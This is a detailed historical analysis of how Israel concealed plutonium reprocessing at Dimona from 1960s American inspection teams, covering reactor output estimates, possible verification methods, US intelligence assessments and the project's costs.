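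When the AEC sent the 1966 report to Congress, its covering letter mentioned a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about three kilograms of plutonium since January 1965. The letter does not show the basis for that figure. The reactor's declared operation since the previous visit would have produced 1.7 kilograms. Making three would have required about 50 more days at full power, which the operators would have had to leave out of the record. Alternatively, the letter's writer may have mistaken the total since start-up, about 3.3 kilograms based on declared operation, for the output since the last visit. Three kilograms would not have been enough for a bomb of the kind Vanunu later described, which used about 4.4 kilograms.

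The team took the low use as a sign that Dimona was a research center. The Israelis' plan to leave the fuel in the reactor until it reached at least 1,200 megawatt-days per tonne also reassured the team, because it would make the plutonium less useful for weapons. But the fuel had reached an average of only 433 by the time of the visit, and the first large batch to come out, 33 elements, had averaged 530. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin assume about 400 for weapons production in those years, so the used fuel the Israelis had was well suited to making bombs.

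The team advised its successors to "demand very concrete evidence" if the reactor was still running so little a year later. By April 1967 the declared operating figure had risen to about 29 percent, though the number is hard to read in the declassified copy. The new team accepted that the reactor's schedule depended mainly on experiments.

Their own figures are inconsistent, however. At 29 percent, the reactor would have added some 2,900 megawatt-days since the last visit, bringing the plutonium made since start-up to about six kilograms. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1967 summary puts 5.1 kilograms in the pond and about six more in the reactor, nearly twice that total, without mentioning the difference. The six kilograms in the reactor may be a forecast of what that fuel would contain when removed. If that much was already there, the reactor must have run much more than the Israelis said.

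The count of used fuel was the best independent check on the record. The Israelis said they had removed 36 elements, or 180 slugs, from the reactor by April 1966. The visitors found 65 slugs in the pond in complete elements and 113 from elements that the staff had taken apart. The other two had gone for examination. All 178 gave off the blue Cherenkov glow, so they were not dummies. In 1967 the pond held 9.58 tonnes, close to the combined weight of those slugs and the reactor's entire load from a year earlier. On this evidence, Israel had not reprocessed any significant amount of the declared fuel.

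The glow could not show how long a slug had been in the reactor, and the count would have missed any fuel loaded and removed between visits. Hiding such fuel would have taken a lot of work, but it was possible. The reactor had to be shut down for refueling, and the 1965 team learned that removing each element took an hour to an hour and a half. At that rate, the staff could empty all 167 positions in seven to ten days of continuous work. The Israelis knew the date of a visit weeks ahead, so they had time to take out an undeclared load, put the declared one back and clear the pond.

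### The dispute over the reactor's power

Ben-Gurion said the reactor's power was 24 megawatts, and his scientists told the visitors 26. Most of the evidence that it could run at higher power in the 1960s came from the scientists themselves. In 1961 Pratt told the first team that the reactor had three cooling loops of 13 megawatts each, which implies a total of 39 megawatts. In 1965 the staff said they could "easily" reach 32 to 32.5 megawatts with only two of the three loops. The hottest point in the fuel was then about 450°C, and the design allowed 550°C.

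Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin therefore assume that the reactor never ran below 39 or 40 megawatts in normal production. They estimate that it made about ten kilograms of plutonium a year from 1964 to 1970, using up to 27 tonnes of uranium a year. An unclassified study prepared for Congress in 1980 similarly put the reactor's capacity at nine to ten kilograms a year from 1965, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Israels Nuclear Inventory Fact Sheet* (2020).

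The larger disagreement is about the reactor's power in later decades. Unnamed American officials said that Israel had raised it to about 70 megawatts in the early 1970s, and Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin calculate that it was 86 megawatts in Vanunu's time. They rely partly on his statement that the fuel rods were two inches (5.08 centimetres) thick, whereas the rods described in 1961 measured 3.56 centimetres. The thicker rods would roughly double the uranium in the same vessel. Critics object that so much extra heat would need larger cooling equipment, and satellite photographs from 1971 and 2021 show the same cooling towers. The two researchers answer that Israel could have replaced the towers' internal parts, but they admit that this is an assumption. In *"Chemical Monitoring" to unlock secrets of the Dimona nuclear reactor*, Ami Dor On repeats a claim of 150 megawatts from unnamed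 foreign sources, without evidence that would make it as credible as the other estimates.

Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin also reject the figure of 40 kilograms of plutonium a year that Hounam reported, citing Vanunu. Vanunu's standard flow rate gives about 21 kilograms, and they argue that 40 would require more uranium and more power than the reactor's design could take. They suggest that the workers were recasting plutonium from older weapons along with the new metal, without Vanunu's knowledge. That would explain the weekly output he reported, but not the faster flow of dissolved fuel he also described.

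For the visits of the 1960s, the reactor's power mattered less than how long it had run. By the end of January 1965 it had run for about 44 days at its declared full power. If it had actually been producing 39 megawatts on those days, it would have made about half a kilogram more plutonium than the visitors calculated. A false control room could have hidden that much, but the Israelis would have had to hide months of operation to conceal enough plutonium for a bomb.

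The devices of June 1967 suggest that Israel irradiated and reprocessed fuel that was in none of the records. Two cores of the size Vanunu described need nearly nine kilograms of plutonium. To produce that much, the reactor would have had to generate about 9,000 megawatt-days, which takes about 345 days at 26 megawatts or 230 at 39. Six weeks before the war, the declared fuel was still in the pond and the reactor, so the plutonium must have come from undeclared fuel unless Israel used much smaller cores or obtained plutonium elsewhere. The Argentine yellowcake could have supplied that fuel, and the log for 1965 and early 1966 showed more than enough idle time to irradiate it. This is an inference from quantities, and proving it would take the reactor's real logs.

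### Waste, laundry water and laboratories

Reprocessing leaves liquid waste so radioactive that it heats itself, so the visitors looked for facilities that could handle it. The waste plant they saw in 1965 was much too small. Its evaporator could handle a few tens of curies, while used fuel contains thousands of times more. The 1965 report describes the shielding as 17 centimetres of concrete and the 1966 report as 18 inches (46 centimetres), but either was too thin. The storage tanks had no cooling coils. The 1965 team also inspected the footings of an extension to the building and saw no preparation for heavy shielding walls.

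In 1966 the three tanks lay empty under twelve metres of earth. Tulipman said they would never hold liquid waste, because bombing or sabotage could spread it. A year later the next team thought at least one tank probably held concentrate from the evaporator. That waste was only mildly radioactive, so the change did not point to reprocessing, but it showed how quickly such an assurance could lapse. The team believed there was no highly radioactive waste at Dimona, but it had no instrument to test this, and the underground plant's waste may never have been sent to those tanks.

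The laundry provided a more sensitive test, though the visitors did not plan it as one. It washed the clothes that staff wore in radiation areas, and its water went to the waste plant. In January 1965 that water was so clean that the waste plant's staff had to add natural uranium to test their process. Workers handling dissolved fuel would probably have left some contamination on their clothes, but the underground plant was not yet running, so the water should have been clean whether or not the plant existed. The reports of 1966 and 1967 do not mention the laundry water, although by then testing it could have helped show whether the plant existed.

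The National Security Archive's editors write that a building the Israelis called a laundry stood over the underground plant. If they are right, the 1965 team walked through that building. But later descriptions of Machon 2 do not mention a laundry, and the filtration building fits them at least as well.

The laboratories also reassured the visitors. Operators of a reprocessing plant must continually measure what is in their solutions, which requires a shielded laboratory for highly radioactive samples. The 1966 team concluded that nothing in the laboratory for radioactive work was large enough or well enough shielded to support such a plant. It reached a similar conclusion about plutonium metal, because the equipment there made buttons of no more than 25 grams. The buttons Vanunu described weighed 130 grams, and the plant made nine a week.

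Both observations were accurate, and they would have been good evidence against an ordinary plant that shared its services with the rest of the site. But an underground plant could contain its own analytical laboratory and metal workshop, and then the laboratories above would look the same whether or not the plant existed. The 1965 team had also noted that the plutonium wing had room for 24 to 36 sealed boxes, and estimated that with six to nine months of changes it could handle a few hundred grams a week. So the team already knew that small-scale equipment did not rule out plans for something larger.

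The visitors might have learned more by tracking supplies. The 1965 report suggested watching Israel's sulfur imports, because large purchases could mean it was extracting more uranium from phosphate. The visitors could have applied the same reasoning to nitric acid and organic solvent, which a reprocessing plant uses in large amounts, or to the electricity, steam and water going into each building. Their reports don't describe any such checks.

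### What sampling might have found

On 20 April 1967, at their first meeting with the Israelis, the Americans asked for permission to take smears, which involves wiping surfaces with paper or cloth so that a laboratory can test for traces of radioactive material. De-Shalit refused at Dimona two days later, saying that the original agreement on the visits ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. Both governments had been observing those terms for years.

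Smears from the right place could have exposed the plant. Any dust that workers carried up from the production hall might have contained both plutonium and fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms. The Israelis could have explained some traces innocently, since they were openly studying French plutonium and could cut up used fuel in shielded cells. Traces in those laboratories would have proved little, but traces in a canteen or a filter store would have been hard to explain. A good enough sample could also have shown roughly when the plutonium was last purified, because one of its isotopes decays into americium at a known rate. Material purified in 1966 would not have come from a French delivery of 1963. But the Israelis could have kept the upper floors free of dust with separate changing rooms and careful cleaning, and a clean smear would then have wrongly reassured the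 visitors.

Chemists could have measured the fission products in a sample of used fuel to work out how much energy the slug had produced, then compared that with the log. A mismatch would have exposed false entries about the declared fuel, but the test would have revealed nothing about slugs that had already been moved underground.

To detect secret fuel loads, the Americans needed to sample something that stayed in the reactor when the fuel changed, such as the heavy water. Its deuterium absorbs a few neutrons and turns into tritium, so the amount of tritium rises with the reactor's total running time. In April 1966 the declared total was equivalent to only about 130 days at full power. If Israel had run a secret load for several months, the heavy water would have contained far more tritium than that could explain, unless the operators had replaced or purified it. This test would have exposed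 the false log, but not where Israel was extracting the plutonium.

Continuous monitoring, by a sealed recorder on the cooling system or an inspector living at the site, would also have detected any long undeclared run of the reactor and each shutdown to change the fuel. The operators could then not have hidden this activity in the months between visits. But a recorder on the reactor would still not have found a room under another building, and an inspector with no right to open walls might have missed it too.

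The most direct sign of a working plant was krypton-85 in the air. Fuel releases this radioactive gas when operators dissolve it, and the gas is difficult to trap because it hardly reacts with anything. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin propose using its absence to confirm, without sending anyone inside, that Dimona is no longer separating plutonium. In the 1960s the method could have missed a plant that was still under construction, or one that released its gas when the wind was favorable, and other countries' reprocessing had already put some krypton-85 into the atmosphere. But a detector downwind would not have depended on what the Israelis chose to show the visitors.

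## Intelligence files on who suspected what

On 2 December 1960, more than five months before the first American team visited Dimona, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee reported that the Israeli project there included a "plutonium separation plant". The committee pooled what American agencies knew about foreign nuclear programs. Burr and Cohen, who published the report in December 2024, call it the only known American intelligence report to state correctly and without qualification that the project included such a plant.

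### What officials believed in December 1960

The committee did not explain how it reached its conclusion. It may have had a source on the French side, or reasoned that a reactor for weapons would need a separation plant. The day before, Henry Gomberg, the nuclear engineer just back from Israel, had told American officials that the reactor could make weapons-grade plutonium. According to Cohen and Burr, he also thought Israel was training more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed. Someone at the Weizmann Institute had upset Gomberg's guide by mentioning plans to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg did not claim to know of a separation plant, but his account could have led the committee to assume there was one.

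President Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about Dimona on 19 December. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, said that the site was not for peaceful uses. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, doubted this because it was unclear whether the site had a separation plant. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, replied that his people believed it did. He added that it would make no sense for the Israelis to do just "part of the job". McCone was right, but his appeal to logic suggests that the Americans had inferred at least part of what they believed about the plant.

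McCone's intelligence staff had been less definite ten days earlier. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site* (1960), they tried to work out what Israel was building from the shapes of the structures. They could not tell whether a tall cylinder was a water tank or an exhaust stack, which would mean an air-cooled reactor like France's first at Marcoule. They thought Israel was most likely building a 100-megawatt heavy-water reactor, about four times as powerful as it later declared, and expected it to make about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year. They took the secrecy as a sign that the plutonium was for weapons, but did not mention a separation plant.

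The agencies' formal estimate of 8 December was also more cautious than the committee. Its drafters accepted that the complex might be for research, electricity, plutonium or some combination, although they judged weapons to be a major purpose. Cohen and Burr contrast this with the committee's certainty, but censorship may explain part of the difference. They noted in 2015 that the released copy lacked the passages that would show whether the drafters thought the complex included reprocessing. The drafters did forecast that Israel would produce some weapons-grade plutonium by 1963 or 1964. To use it in a bomb by then, Israel would have needed its own separation plant or access to a French one.

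Members of Congress heard about the project almost at once. JTA's *Report on Israel's Ability to Produce an Atomic Bomb Is Denied* cites a *Washington Post* story that State Department and CIA officials secretly briefed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 9 December. In January the State Department sent the committee a long written summary that did not mention a separation plant. Cohen and Burr find the omission odd, but the summary covered what the French and Israeli governments had said officially, and neither was likely to have volunteered information about the plant.

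### The post-mortem

The U.S. Intelligence Board wanted to know why the agencies had taken so long to discover Dimona. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961), a draft dated 31 January, concluded that the agencies had enough evidence but had communicated and analyzed it badly, and that with better work they might have seen through Israel's "secrecy or deception" at least a year earlier.

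Cohen and Burr describe how officials misfiled some of the evidence and were slow to act on other parts. When the embassy reported Bergmann's remark of April 1958 about an "experimental reactor", the State Department filed it under research and development instead of nuclear energy, where a specialist would have looked. In June 1959 Norwegian diplomats told an AEC official that Norway was selling heavy water to Israel. The American embassy in Oslo sent a record of the conversation to Washington, but no senior official saw it until December 1960. By then the CIA had learned of the sale independently. After the businessman's tip of July 1960, the CIA drew up a list of questions that included whether Israel was building a separation plant. The State Department sent the list to its embassy in October with only "routine" priority.

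Israeli deception accounts for only some of these ordinary failures. Bergmann may have misled the Americans in 1958, but Israel had no part in misfiling the report or mislaying the Norwegian memorandum. The committee was judging its own member agencies, though, and its draft carried a fairly low classification. The draft did not explicitly mention flights by the U-2 spy plane, so Cohen and Burr suspect that a more secret version may exist.

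### Estimates that waited for a decision

After the first visit, in May 1961, analysts still suspected Israel's purpose but stopped assuming that the reprocessing plant existed. Ynetnews' *'U.S. knew about nuke plans'* describes a CIA estimate written several months later. France and Israel were the only countries that the CIA was convinced had already decided to go nuclear, but it treated Israeli plutonium production as only a possibility. British analysts took a similar view that year. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes their judgment that the program's purpose was "partly military" and that Israel could put the finished installations to military use unless something prevented it.

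By 1963 the standard American position was that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, and the agencies repeated this in estimates that January and April. Analysts also commonly judged that the reactor could supply plutonium for one or two weapons a year, so they watched for an Israeli decision to build the missing plant. An American diplomat in Tel Aviv thought that detecting a crash program would take "a fairly careful watch on the activities of the dozen or so top scientists", according to the National Security Archive. But the watchers would have been looking for a change in the scientists' behavior, and there would have been none if the scientists had been working towards a weapon all along.

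The January 1965 visit left American analysts more puzzled. That May, State Department intelligence chief Thomas Hughes sent the secretary of state an analysis titled *Implications of the 1965 Dimona Inspection Findings* (Hughes, 1965). His analysts accepted as fact that Israel had no extraction plant, but they saw that a weapons program could start without one. The operators could irradiate fuel, store it indefinitely and process a whole load in a few weeks once they had a plant. The analysts also calculated that 100 tons of Argentine uranium oxide would last a research program about twenty years, and felt "forced to assume" that Israel had made some preparations to produce plutonium.

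Yet more than a year after start-up, the reactor still held its first load of French fuel, and the fuel plant had shut down. This suggested to the analysts that Israel was not trying to make plutonium as fast as it could. They considered whether Dimona was a bluff to frighten the Arab states, but thought it had cost far too much for that, and too much to be only a research center.

The analysts then argued that a weapons program made little military sense. The reactor could supply plutonium for about two bombs a year at most, and tests would use up the first few years' supply. Israel could not test in secret, and its first test would provoke an attack instead of deterring one. The analysts suggested that Israel had perhaps realized this and was counting on France for warheads for the MD-620, the missile the two countries were developing, but they admitted they had no evidence of such a deal.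 James Spain, who sent the paper to a colleague in Tel Aviv, wrote that he hoped "we are not living with Alice in Wonderland".

Each step in the analysts' reasoning followed reasonably from the one before, but they began by wrongly assuming that Israel had no reprocessing plant and would have to test a design before relying on it. Two years later Israel assembled its first devices without any known test.

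### Webber, Kissinger and Komer

Robert Webber, the science attaché who debriefed the visiting teams in Tel Aviv, was less easily reassured. He had a doctorate in physics from Yale and had worked for the Naval Research Laboratory. In April 1965 he listed nine facilities that a country starting from scratch would need to build and test a bomb, and described how far Israel had got with each. He concluded that the Israelis had created "a flexible basis of choice". Hughes's analysts cited him as the source of the bluff theory, but according to the Jewish Virtual Library posting, he had examined the theory in order to reject it.

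That November, Webber told State Department officials that Dimona made no sense except as the basis for a weapons project. He had seen no sign of a separation plant there, but he believed Israel was "active somewhere and somehow on this missing link". He said the inspectors had been satisfied with what they saw, but he was not. He also believed Israel was only preparing to produce weapons later, so Cohen and Burr are a little generous in thinking he may have been the only American official who understood what Dimona was for. Webber died in 1977, nine years before Vanunu's story appeared.

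Henry Kissinger reached a firmer conclusion after meeting Israeli leaders and talking to scientists at the Weizmann Institute and in Beersheba. He described the meetings to the embassy on 1 February 1965, two days after the inspectors' visit. In 1962 he had found Israelis "puzzled and indefinite" about whether they needed nuclear weapons, but he said they were now sure that they needed them and could make them. He strongly believed that Israel had already begun building them, and thought only an ironclad American security guarantee would change its mind.

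Kissinger had no technical evidence, and his hosts may have had reasons for being so open. Peres probably had to approve the meetings with the scientists, and Cohen and Burr wonder whether he wanted Kissinger to get this impression. An American who believed that Israel was close to a bomb might have been readier to offer a guarantee or advanced weapons. Still, Kissinger, who asked what the Israelis wanted, was right, and the inspectors who spent that same week studying what the buildings could do were wrong.

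In Washington, Robert Komer read the inspectors' findings on 6 February and called them "reassuring". But he warned McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, that "knowing we're zeroed in on Dimona Israel could be planning weapons fabrication somewhere else". The State Department had sent Bundy its own concerns the day before, including the limits on the visit and Israel's refusal to discuss its uranium purchases. Komer was partly right, since Israel did assemble its first devices away from Dimona. However, he accepted the inspectors' word that the site itself was clean, and Webber did much the same when he placed the missing plant "somewhere". Neither man is known to have suggested that the plant was at Dimona and the inspectors had missed it.

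### The reports from Tel Aviv in 1967

In February 1967 several Israelis told the American embassy that Israel had finished, or was about to finish, a separation plant at Dimona. They added that the reactor had been running at full capacity and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. Burr and Cohen say that this led to the first known American document to treat systematic Israeli deception about Dimona as a factual claim, a 9 March memorandum by Hughes's bureau titled *Nuclear Developments* (Hughes, 1967).

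Hughes wrote that his analysts could "neither prove nor disprove" the claims. They had no physical evidence or first-hand witness but found the claims plausible. The memorandum discusses the Committee for Nuclear Disarmament as a source. Its members were mostly professors at the Hebrew University and the Technion, Israel's technical university, and they had campaigned against an Israeli bomb since 1961. Hughes considered them biased and remote from the government's inner circle. But he noted that they might have colleagues or relatives working at Dimona and recommended cultivating them.

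A second report, whose origin is redacted, gave no location for the plant but put its capacity at 250 kilograms of fuel a day. The analysts thought this unlikely. One of the 1966 visitors had estimated that Israel could install a small plant at Dimona in 12 to 18 months without visible new construction. Such a plant might process 100 kilograms a day, enough for one or two bombs a year. A plant that could process 250 kilograms a day would be much larger, and the analysts did not believe Israel could have hidden it in the complex the visitors had seen.

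The figure looks much more credible now, because the standard flow that Vanunu described for the underground plant works out at about 225 kilograms of uranium a day. The match could be a coincidence, and Israel may have changed the plant before Vanunu worked there. But if the figure came from someone who knew the plant, the analysts doubted it because they pictured a plant inside the buildings above ground, the same assumption that made the underground site such an effective hiding place.

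Hughes was equally careful about the reactor, because the embassy's informants had not said how often the operators changed the fuel. Like the 1966 visitors, he thought Israel had a reasonable chance of using the missing Argentine uranium unnoticed. He doubted the informants' forecast that Israel could produce a weapon in six to eight weeks, because American analysts expected warhead design to take about two years, but he allowed that it might "assemble and stockpile a small number of untested devices". Israel did so about three months later, so the informants' forecast was far closer than the analysts'.

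The analysts also looked for clues in Israeli politics. They found it reassuring that Bergmann, who reportedly favored nuclear weapons, had left the atomic energy commission. Eshkol had also allowed the commission to grow from three members to fourteen, which seemed odd if it was overseeing secret weapons work. But Hughes noted that a much smaller group higher up might be making the real decisions.

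Other officials gave the reports less weight. On 17 February Rodger Davies, who handled Near Eastern affairs at the State Department, wrote that his bureau viewed them "with reservations" until it had a fuller assessment. In 1964 he had been among the strongest advocates of an early inspection. On 9 March, the date of Hughes's memorandum, Ambassador Barbour wrote to Davies that such caution was "well placed" and that he doubted Dimona was "running at full blast". Both comments are in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

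Hughes believed only another inspection could settle whether Israel had installed a plant, and he urged that it take place without delay. The next team visited Dimona on 22 April and reported that no such plant existed. Cohen and Burr do not know whether its members had read the memorandum. The team asked about Saint-Gobain and requested permission to take smears, so they had heard something, but officials could have briefed them from the raw reports or older suspicions without using Hughes's paper.

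Hughes's advice made sense if an inspection could find the plant. But the Israelis had prepared the site to pass one, so following the advice meant checking the best information Washington is known to have had against the evidence Israel controlled most closely. By deceiving three or four visiting scientists, Israel could also mislead people in Washington who had never trusted its account.

### Deceived, uninformed or unwilling

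Historians and former officials disagree about how to explain the American failure. Cohen and Burr attribute it mostly to Israel's deception efforts, which they call "fully successful" in their 2020 posting. The secret American papers support them, because officials who knew about the plant would have had no reason to send one another elaborate theories about French warheads. But the papers show only what the officials who wrote them knew, and others may have had access to more. They also show that the deception was much better at hiding the plant than at hiding Israel's intentions. This explanation would be stronger if a paper from 1961 or 1962 showed that an analyst dropped the committee's finding because the visitors had seen no plant.

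Another possibility is that officials shared the 1960 finding with only a few people. Cohen and Burr call its disappearance "a mystery" otherwise. John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv from 1964 to 1968, made a harsher claim. He told Cohen in the 1990s that Israel's sympathizers in American intelligence had deliberately concealed information or bypassed the usual channels. Cohen did not publicize the accusation while Hadden was alive, and he has not offered documents to support it.

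By October 1964 McCone, who had told Eisenhower that Dimona had a separation plant, was director of the CIA, yet the agency helped write an assessment that assumed Israel had no such plant. That is hard to explain if the finding simply got lost. McCone could have kept what he knew from his analysts, but it is simpler to suppose that he had inferred the plant's existence in 1960 and gave up the idea after the visits. The source material for the committee's December report would show which explanation is right, and so might McCone's file on Israel, which the National Archives still held as classified in 2015. The briefing papers for the April 1967 team would show whether officials were still withholding reports from the people they sent to Dimona.

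In *The Samson Option*, Hersh writes that American leaders shared and sanctioned Israel's secret and at times "willfully ignored" it. His evidence includes the memories of Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center. Brugioni said that U-2 photographs from 1958 showed a probable nuclear site in the Negev, and that his director took them to Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the AEC. Neither man reacted, and Brugioni came away with the impression that Eisenhower wanted Israel to have the bomb. Their silence is weak evidence for that, and when the matter came up in December 1960, Eisenhower pressed for international inspections.

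Kennedy's 1963 threat is also hard to reconcile with a wish to stay ignorant, since he risked relations with an ally to get scientists into the site. There is much stronger evidence that American officials were reluctant to act. In late 1960 a senior State Department official tried to "calm down" the CIA and other agencies so that nobody would cut off aid to Israel. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen, 2006) describes a deeper ambivalence. Kennedy feared a world of 20 to 30 nuclear states, but the United States was unwilling to guarantee Israel's borders, which made it awkward to deny Israel the ultimate defense.

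An official who dreads a confrontation can avoid one without suppressing evidence, by accepting a slightly less thorough inspection or by welcoming a cautious reading of an alarming report, as Barbour did in 1967. The title of the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020) suggests that Cohen and Burr think both played a part. To prove Hersh's stronger claim, a historian would need a record of a president or senior adviser receiving a specific report of the plant and deciding not to pursue it, and nobody has published one.

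### The Nixon-Meir understanding

By the time Nixon had to settle his policy, some officials no longer considered an Israeli bomb a distant possibility. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, called the program "the single most dangerous phenomenon" in an already dangerous region. He thought Israel was only months away from finishing a weapon, according to trenchart.us' *There Was a Time When the United States Feared Israel’s Nukes*. He doubted that canceling a sale of American fighter aircraft would stop the program. His estimate was already out of date, because Israel had assembled its first devices in 1967.

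Under the private understanding of 1969, Nixon accepted Israel as a de facto nuclear power as long as it kept its status secret. Cohen and Burr argue that Johnson had prepared the way by recognizing how little leverage he had and beginning to overlook Israel's program. The bargain shows that Nixon believed Israel had a nuclear capability or would soon have one, since otherwise there would have been nothing to keep secret. Neither the bargain nor the released files show when Washington learned about the underground plant.

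After that, the visits no longer served either government. Nixon would not have believed another favorable report, and an unfavorable one would have exposed the weapons program he had agreed to leave alone. The last team went in July 1969. According to Cohen and Burr, no American president since then has acknowledged the Israeli bomb or pressed Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

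## Budget figures and the cost of the deception

Nobody has published an accounting of what the deception at Dimona cost. Cohen and Burr describe a politically and technically complex "full deception campaign" but do not estimate its cost. Any estimate has to start from figures for the whole site, most of which the Israelis gave to the Americans they were deceiving.

### Running costs and staff

The visitors collected budget and staffing figures three years in a row. The 1965 figures are in the report that Brown forwarded, and the 1966 and 1967 figures are in the Atomic Energy Commission's reports for those years.

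| Visit | Yearly budget | Research | Staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | 26 million Israeli pounds, excluding research | 5 million pounds requested | About 1,300 | Not stated |
| April 1966 | $10 million, including research | Possibly about $5 million | 1,200 | 150 |
| April 1967 | 31 million pounds ($10.3 million) | Not stated | About 1,200 | About 160 |

If Pratt had received all the research money he asked for in 1965, his total would have been 31 million Israeli pounds (three to the dollar), the same as the budget two years later. According to Haaretz, the January 1965 visitors came away with a picture of "institutional slowdown and budget cuts", but the later totals show no sign of a deep cut.

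The research figure for 1966, $5 million, looks like a mistake. It was equal to 15 million Israeli pounds, three times what Pratt had requested, and would have left only 15 million pounds for everything else, compared with 26 million the year before. The team may have heard "five million" in pounds and recorded it in dollars. In that case, research took about a sixth of the budget, or some $1.7 million a year.

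All these figures may leave out the underground plant, where about 150 people worked in Vanunu's time. If the first crew was similar in size, the Israelis either left it out of the total or counted it among the site's other employees. Counting it among the others would have been easy, because in 1967 more than 1,000 of the 1,200 employees were not technical staff, and the visitors had no way to check what they did. Tulipman said that he had tried to reduce the non-scientific staff but that the unions made it difficult, which would have explained any surplus. But a remote site with its own guards, workshops, laundry and steam plant needed many such workers, so their number does not prove that the underground crew was counted among them.

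The hosts said half of the 1967 budget went on salaries, which comes to about 12,900 pounds ($4,300) per employee. If Israeli pay scales at the time were much lower, the salary budget probably also covered people left out of the headcount. But the defense ministry could have paid for the underground plant directly, in which case the cost would not appear in Dimona's budget.

### What the site cost to build

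In January 1964 a member of the U.S. Inspection Team guessed that the site had cost 160 to 170 million pounds to build, or $53 million to $57 million. The Israelis seemed surprised. Pratt replied that the true cost would be somewhat higher, because the reactor had gone about 30 percent over its estimate and the site as a whole about 20 percent. The team settled on $60 million and thought this was probably the world's largest investment per head in nuclear development.

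The guess was close to the figures that Israeli leaders were using. *Israel Began Nuclear Weapons Program Without Telling Gov't, Knesset, Memos Show* (2019), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik News, summarizes papers obtained by the Israeli historian Adam Raz. According to this summary, Peres estimated the cost at about $53 million in April 1962, and the cabinet discussed $60 million in 1964. Yigal Allon, a minister who doubted that Israel could afford Dimona, thought the real cost was "three times" as much. Pratt may therefore have given the Americans the same figure that Israeli ministers had heard, and it may have been far too low.

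The highest estimate, $340 million, comes from a single sentence in the *Undated, unsigned handwritten note, presumably written by Minister Pinchas Sapir*, asking whether ministers would have voted for Dimona had they known it would cost that much. The archive that published the note believes that Sapir sent it to another minister, Yisrael Galili, but warns readers to treat it as unauthenticated because of the unusual way it came to light. Sputnik News attributes it to Abba Eban. Even if the note is genuine, it does not explain what the $340 million covered. The total might include the underground plant, or several years of running costs at about $10 million a year.

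Part of the money came from private donors. Michael Karpin, an Israeli journalist, wrote in his book *The Bomb in the Basement* that some 25 millionaires gave about $40 million over two years from the end of 1958. *The Inside Story of How Israel Built Nuclear Weapons* (The National Interest, 2018) quotes him and says that Ben-Gurion had asked Abraham Feinberg for help. It also says that Israel probably paid France at least $80 million to $100 million, but it gives no source for this and says the full cost is unknown. Ben-Gurion worried that the army would oppose the project if he took the money from the defense budget, so the private fund helped him avoid opposition at home as well as attention abroad.

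American officials' early estimates of Dimona's cost also varied widely. In December 1960 Eisenhower put it at $100 million to $200 million, though the National Security Archive notes that the basis for his figure is unclear. The following May, within a week of the first visit, a State Department memorandum in the Jewish Virtual Library valued the reactor and its supporting plant at $35 million. This estimate used American prices and apparently covered only what Israel had shown or described to the visitors.

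| Estimate | Who made it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| $35 million | State Department, May 1961 | Reactor ($15 million) and supporting plant ($20 million), at American prices |
| $53 million | Peres, April 1962 | The reactor, according to Sputnik News |
| $60 million | U.S. Inspection Team, January 1964 | The site as the visitors knew it |
| $80 million to $100 million or more | The National Interest | Payment to France, in 1960 dollars |
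| $100 million to $200 million | Eisenhower, December 1960 | The whole project |
| $180 million | Allon, at three times the 1964 figure | Not clear |
| $340 million | Unsigned note, undated | Not clear |

The cost of the deception includes only what the program spent or gave up because it had to disguise its purpose: extra construction, preparation for each visit, limits on normal operation, the upkeep of a believable research program, and diplomacy. The gap between $60 million and $340 million does not measure that cost. Israel would have needed a reprocessing plant for a weapons program even if it had built one openly, so most of whatever it spent on the plant was the cost of making plutonium.

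### Extra construction

The largest item was probably the excavation for six underground levels, but nobody has published its cost. The Israelis buried the plant partly to hide it, but also because the surrounding earth helps provide shielding and because they feared an Egyptian air attack. By 1966, according to the Atomic Energy Commission, two military posts guarded the site, and the acting American science attaché thought some of Israel's new Hawk anti-aircraft missiles were nearby. A year later the visitors saw "extra heavy protection" that the Israelis had built for the reactor and its used fuel.

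Israel might therefore have put the plant underground even if it had nothing to hide. But it left the reactor, an obvious target, above ground and protected it in other ways, and it might have accepted the same risk for a reprocessing plant that it did not need to hide. An engineering study comparing surface and underground designs would show how much the excavation added to the cost, but not how much of that addition was for secrecy.

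Only a few items had no purpose except deception. Bricking up lifts would have cost very little. A dummy control room with working instruments, if it existed, would have cost more, though operators could also have trained in it.

The small reactor at Soreq is a harder case because Cohen and Burr regard it as camouflage for Dimona, but it also trained scientists and supported real research. JTA's *Israel Reveals New Atomic Reactor Is in Operation Near Tel Aviv* gives its cost as 6 million pounds, then about $3.3 million. That is an upper limit on what Israel spent on Soreq as a decoy, and about a third of what Dimona cost to run for one year.

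### An illustration: three weeks of preparation

Nobody has reported how many people took part in the weeks of preparation that Cohen and Burr describe, but a simple calculation can show the scale of the expense. Suppose that all the staff spent three weeks a year on preparation and that salaries took half of the 1967 budget of 31 million pounds:

15.5 million × 3/52 = about 0.9 million pounds

That is about $300,000, or 3 percent of the budget. The figure is an illustration, not an estimate, and excludes all capital spending.

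The figure is too high because it assumes that everyone took part. Only three or four dozen employees came in for the 1964 visit, and the Israelis wanted as few people as possible to know why the Americans were there. Cooks and drivers would have had nothing to rehearse, and if only the 160 technical staff had prepared, the cost at average pay would have been about 120,000 pounds, or 0.4 percent of the budget. Some of the work, such as tidying the laboratories and updating the uranium log, would have been useful without a visit. Dimona lost little ordinary working time to the visits themselves because they were held on Saturdays.

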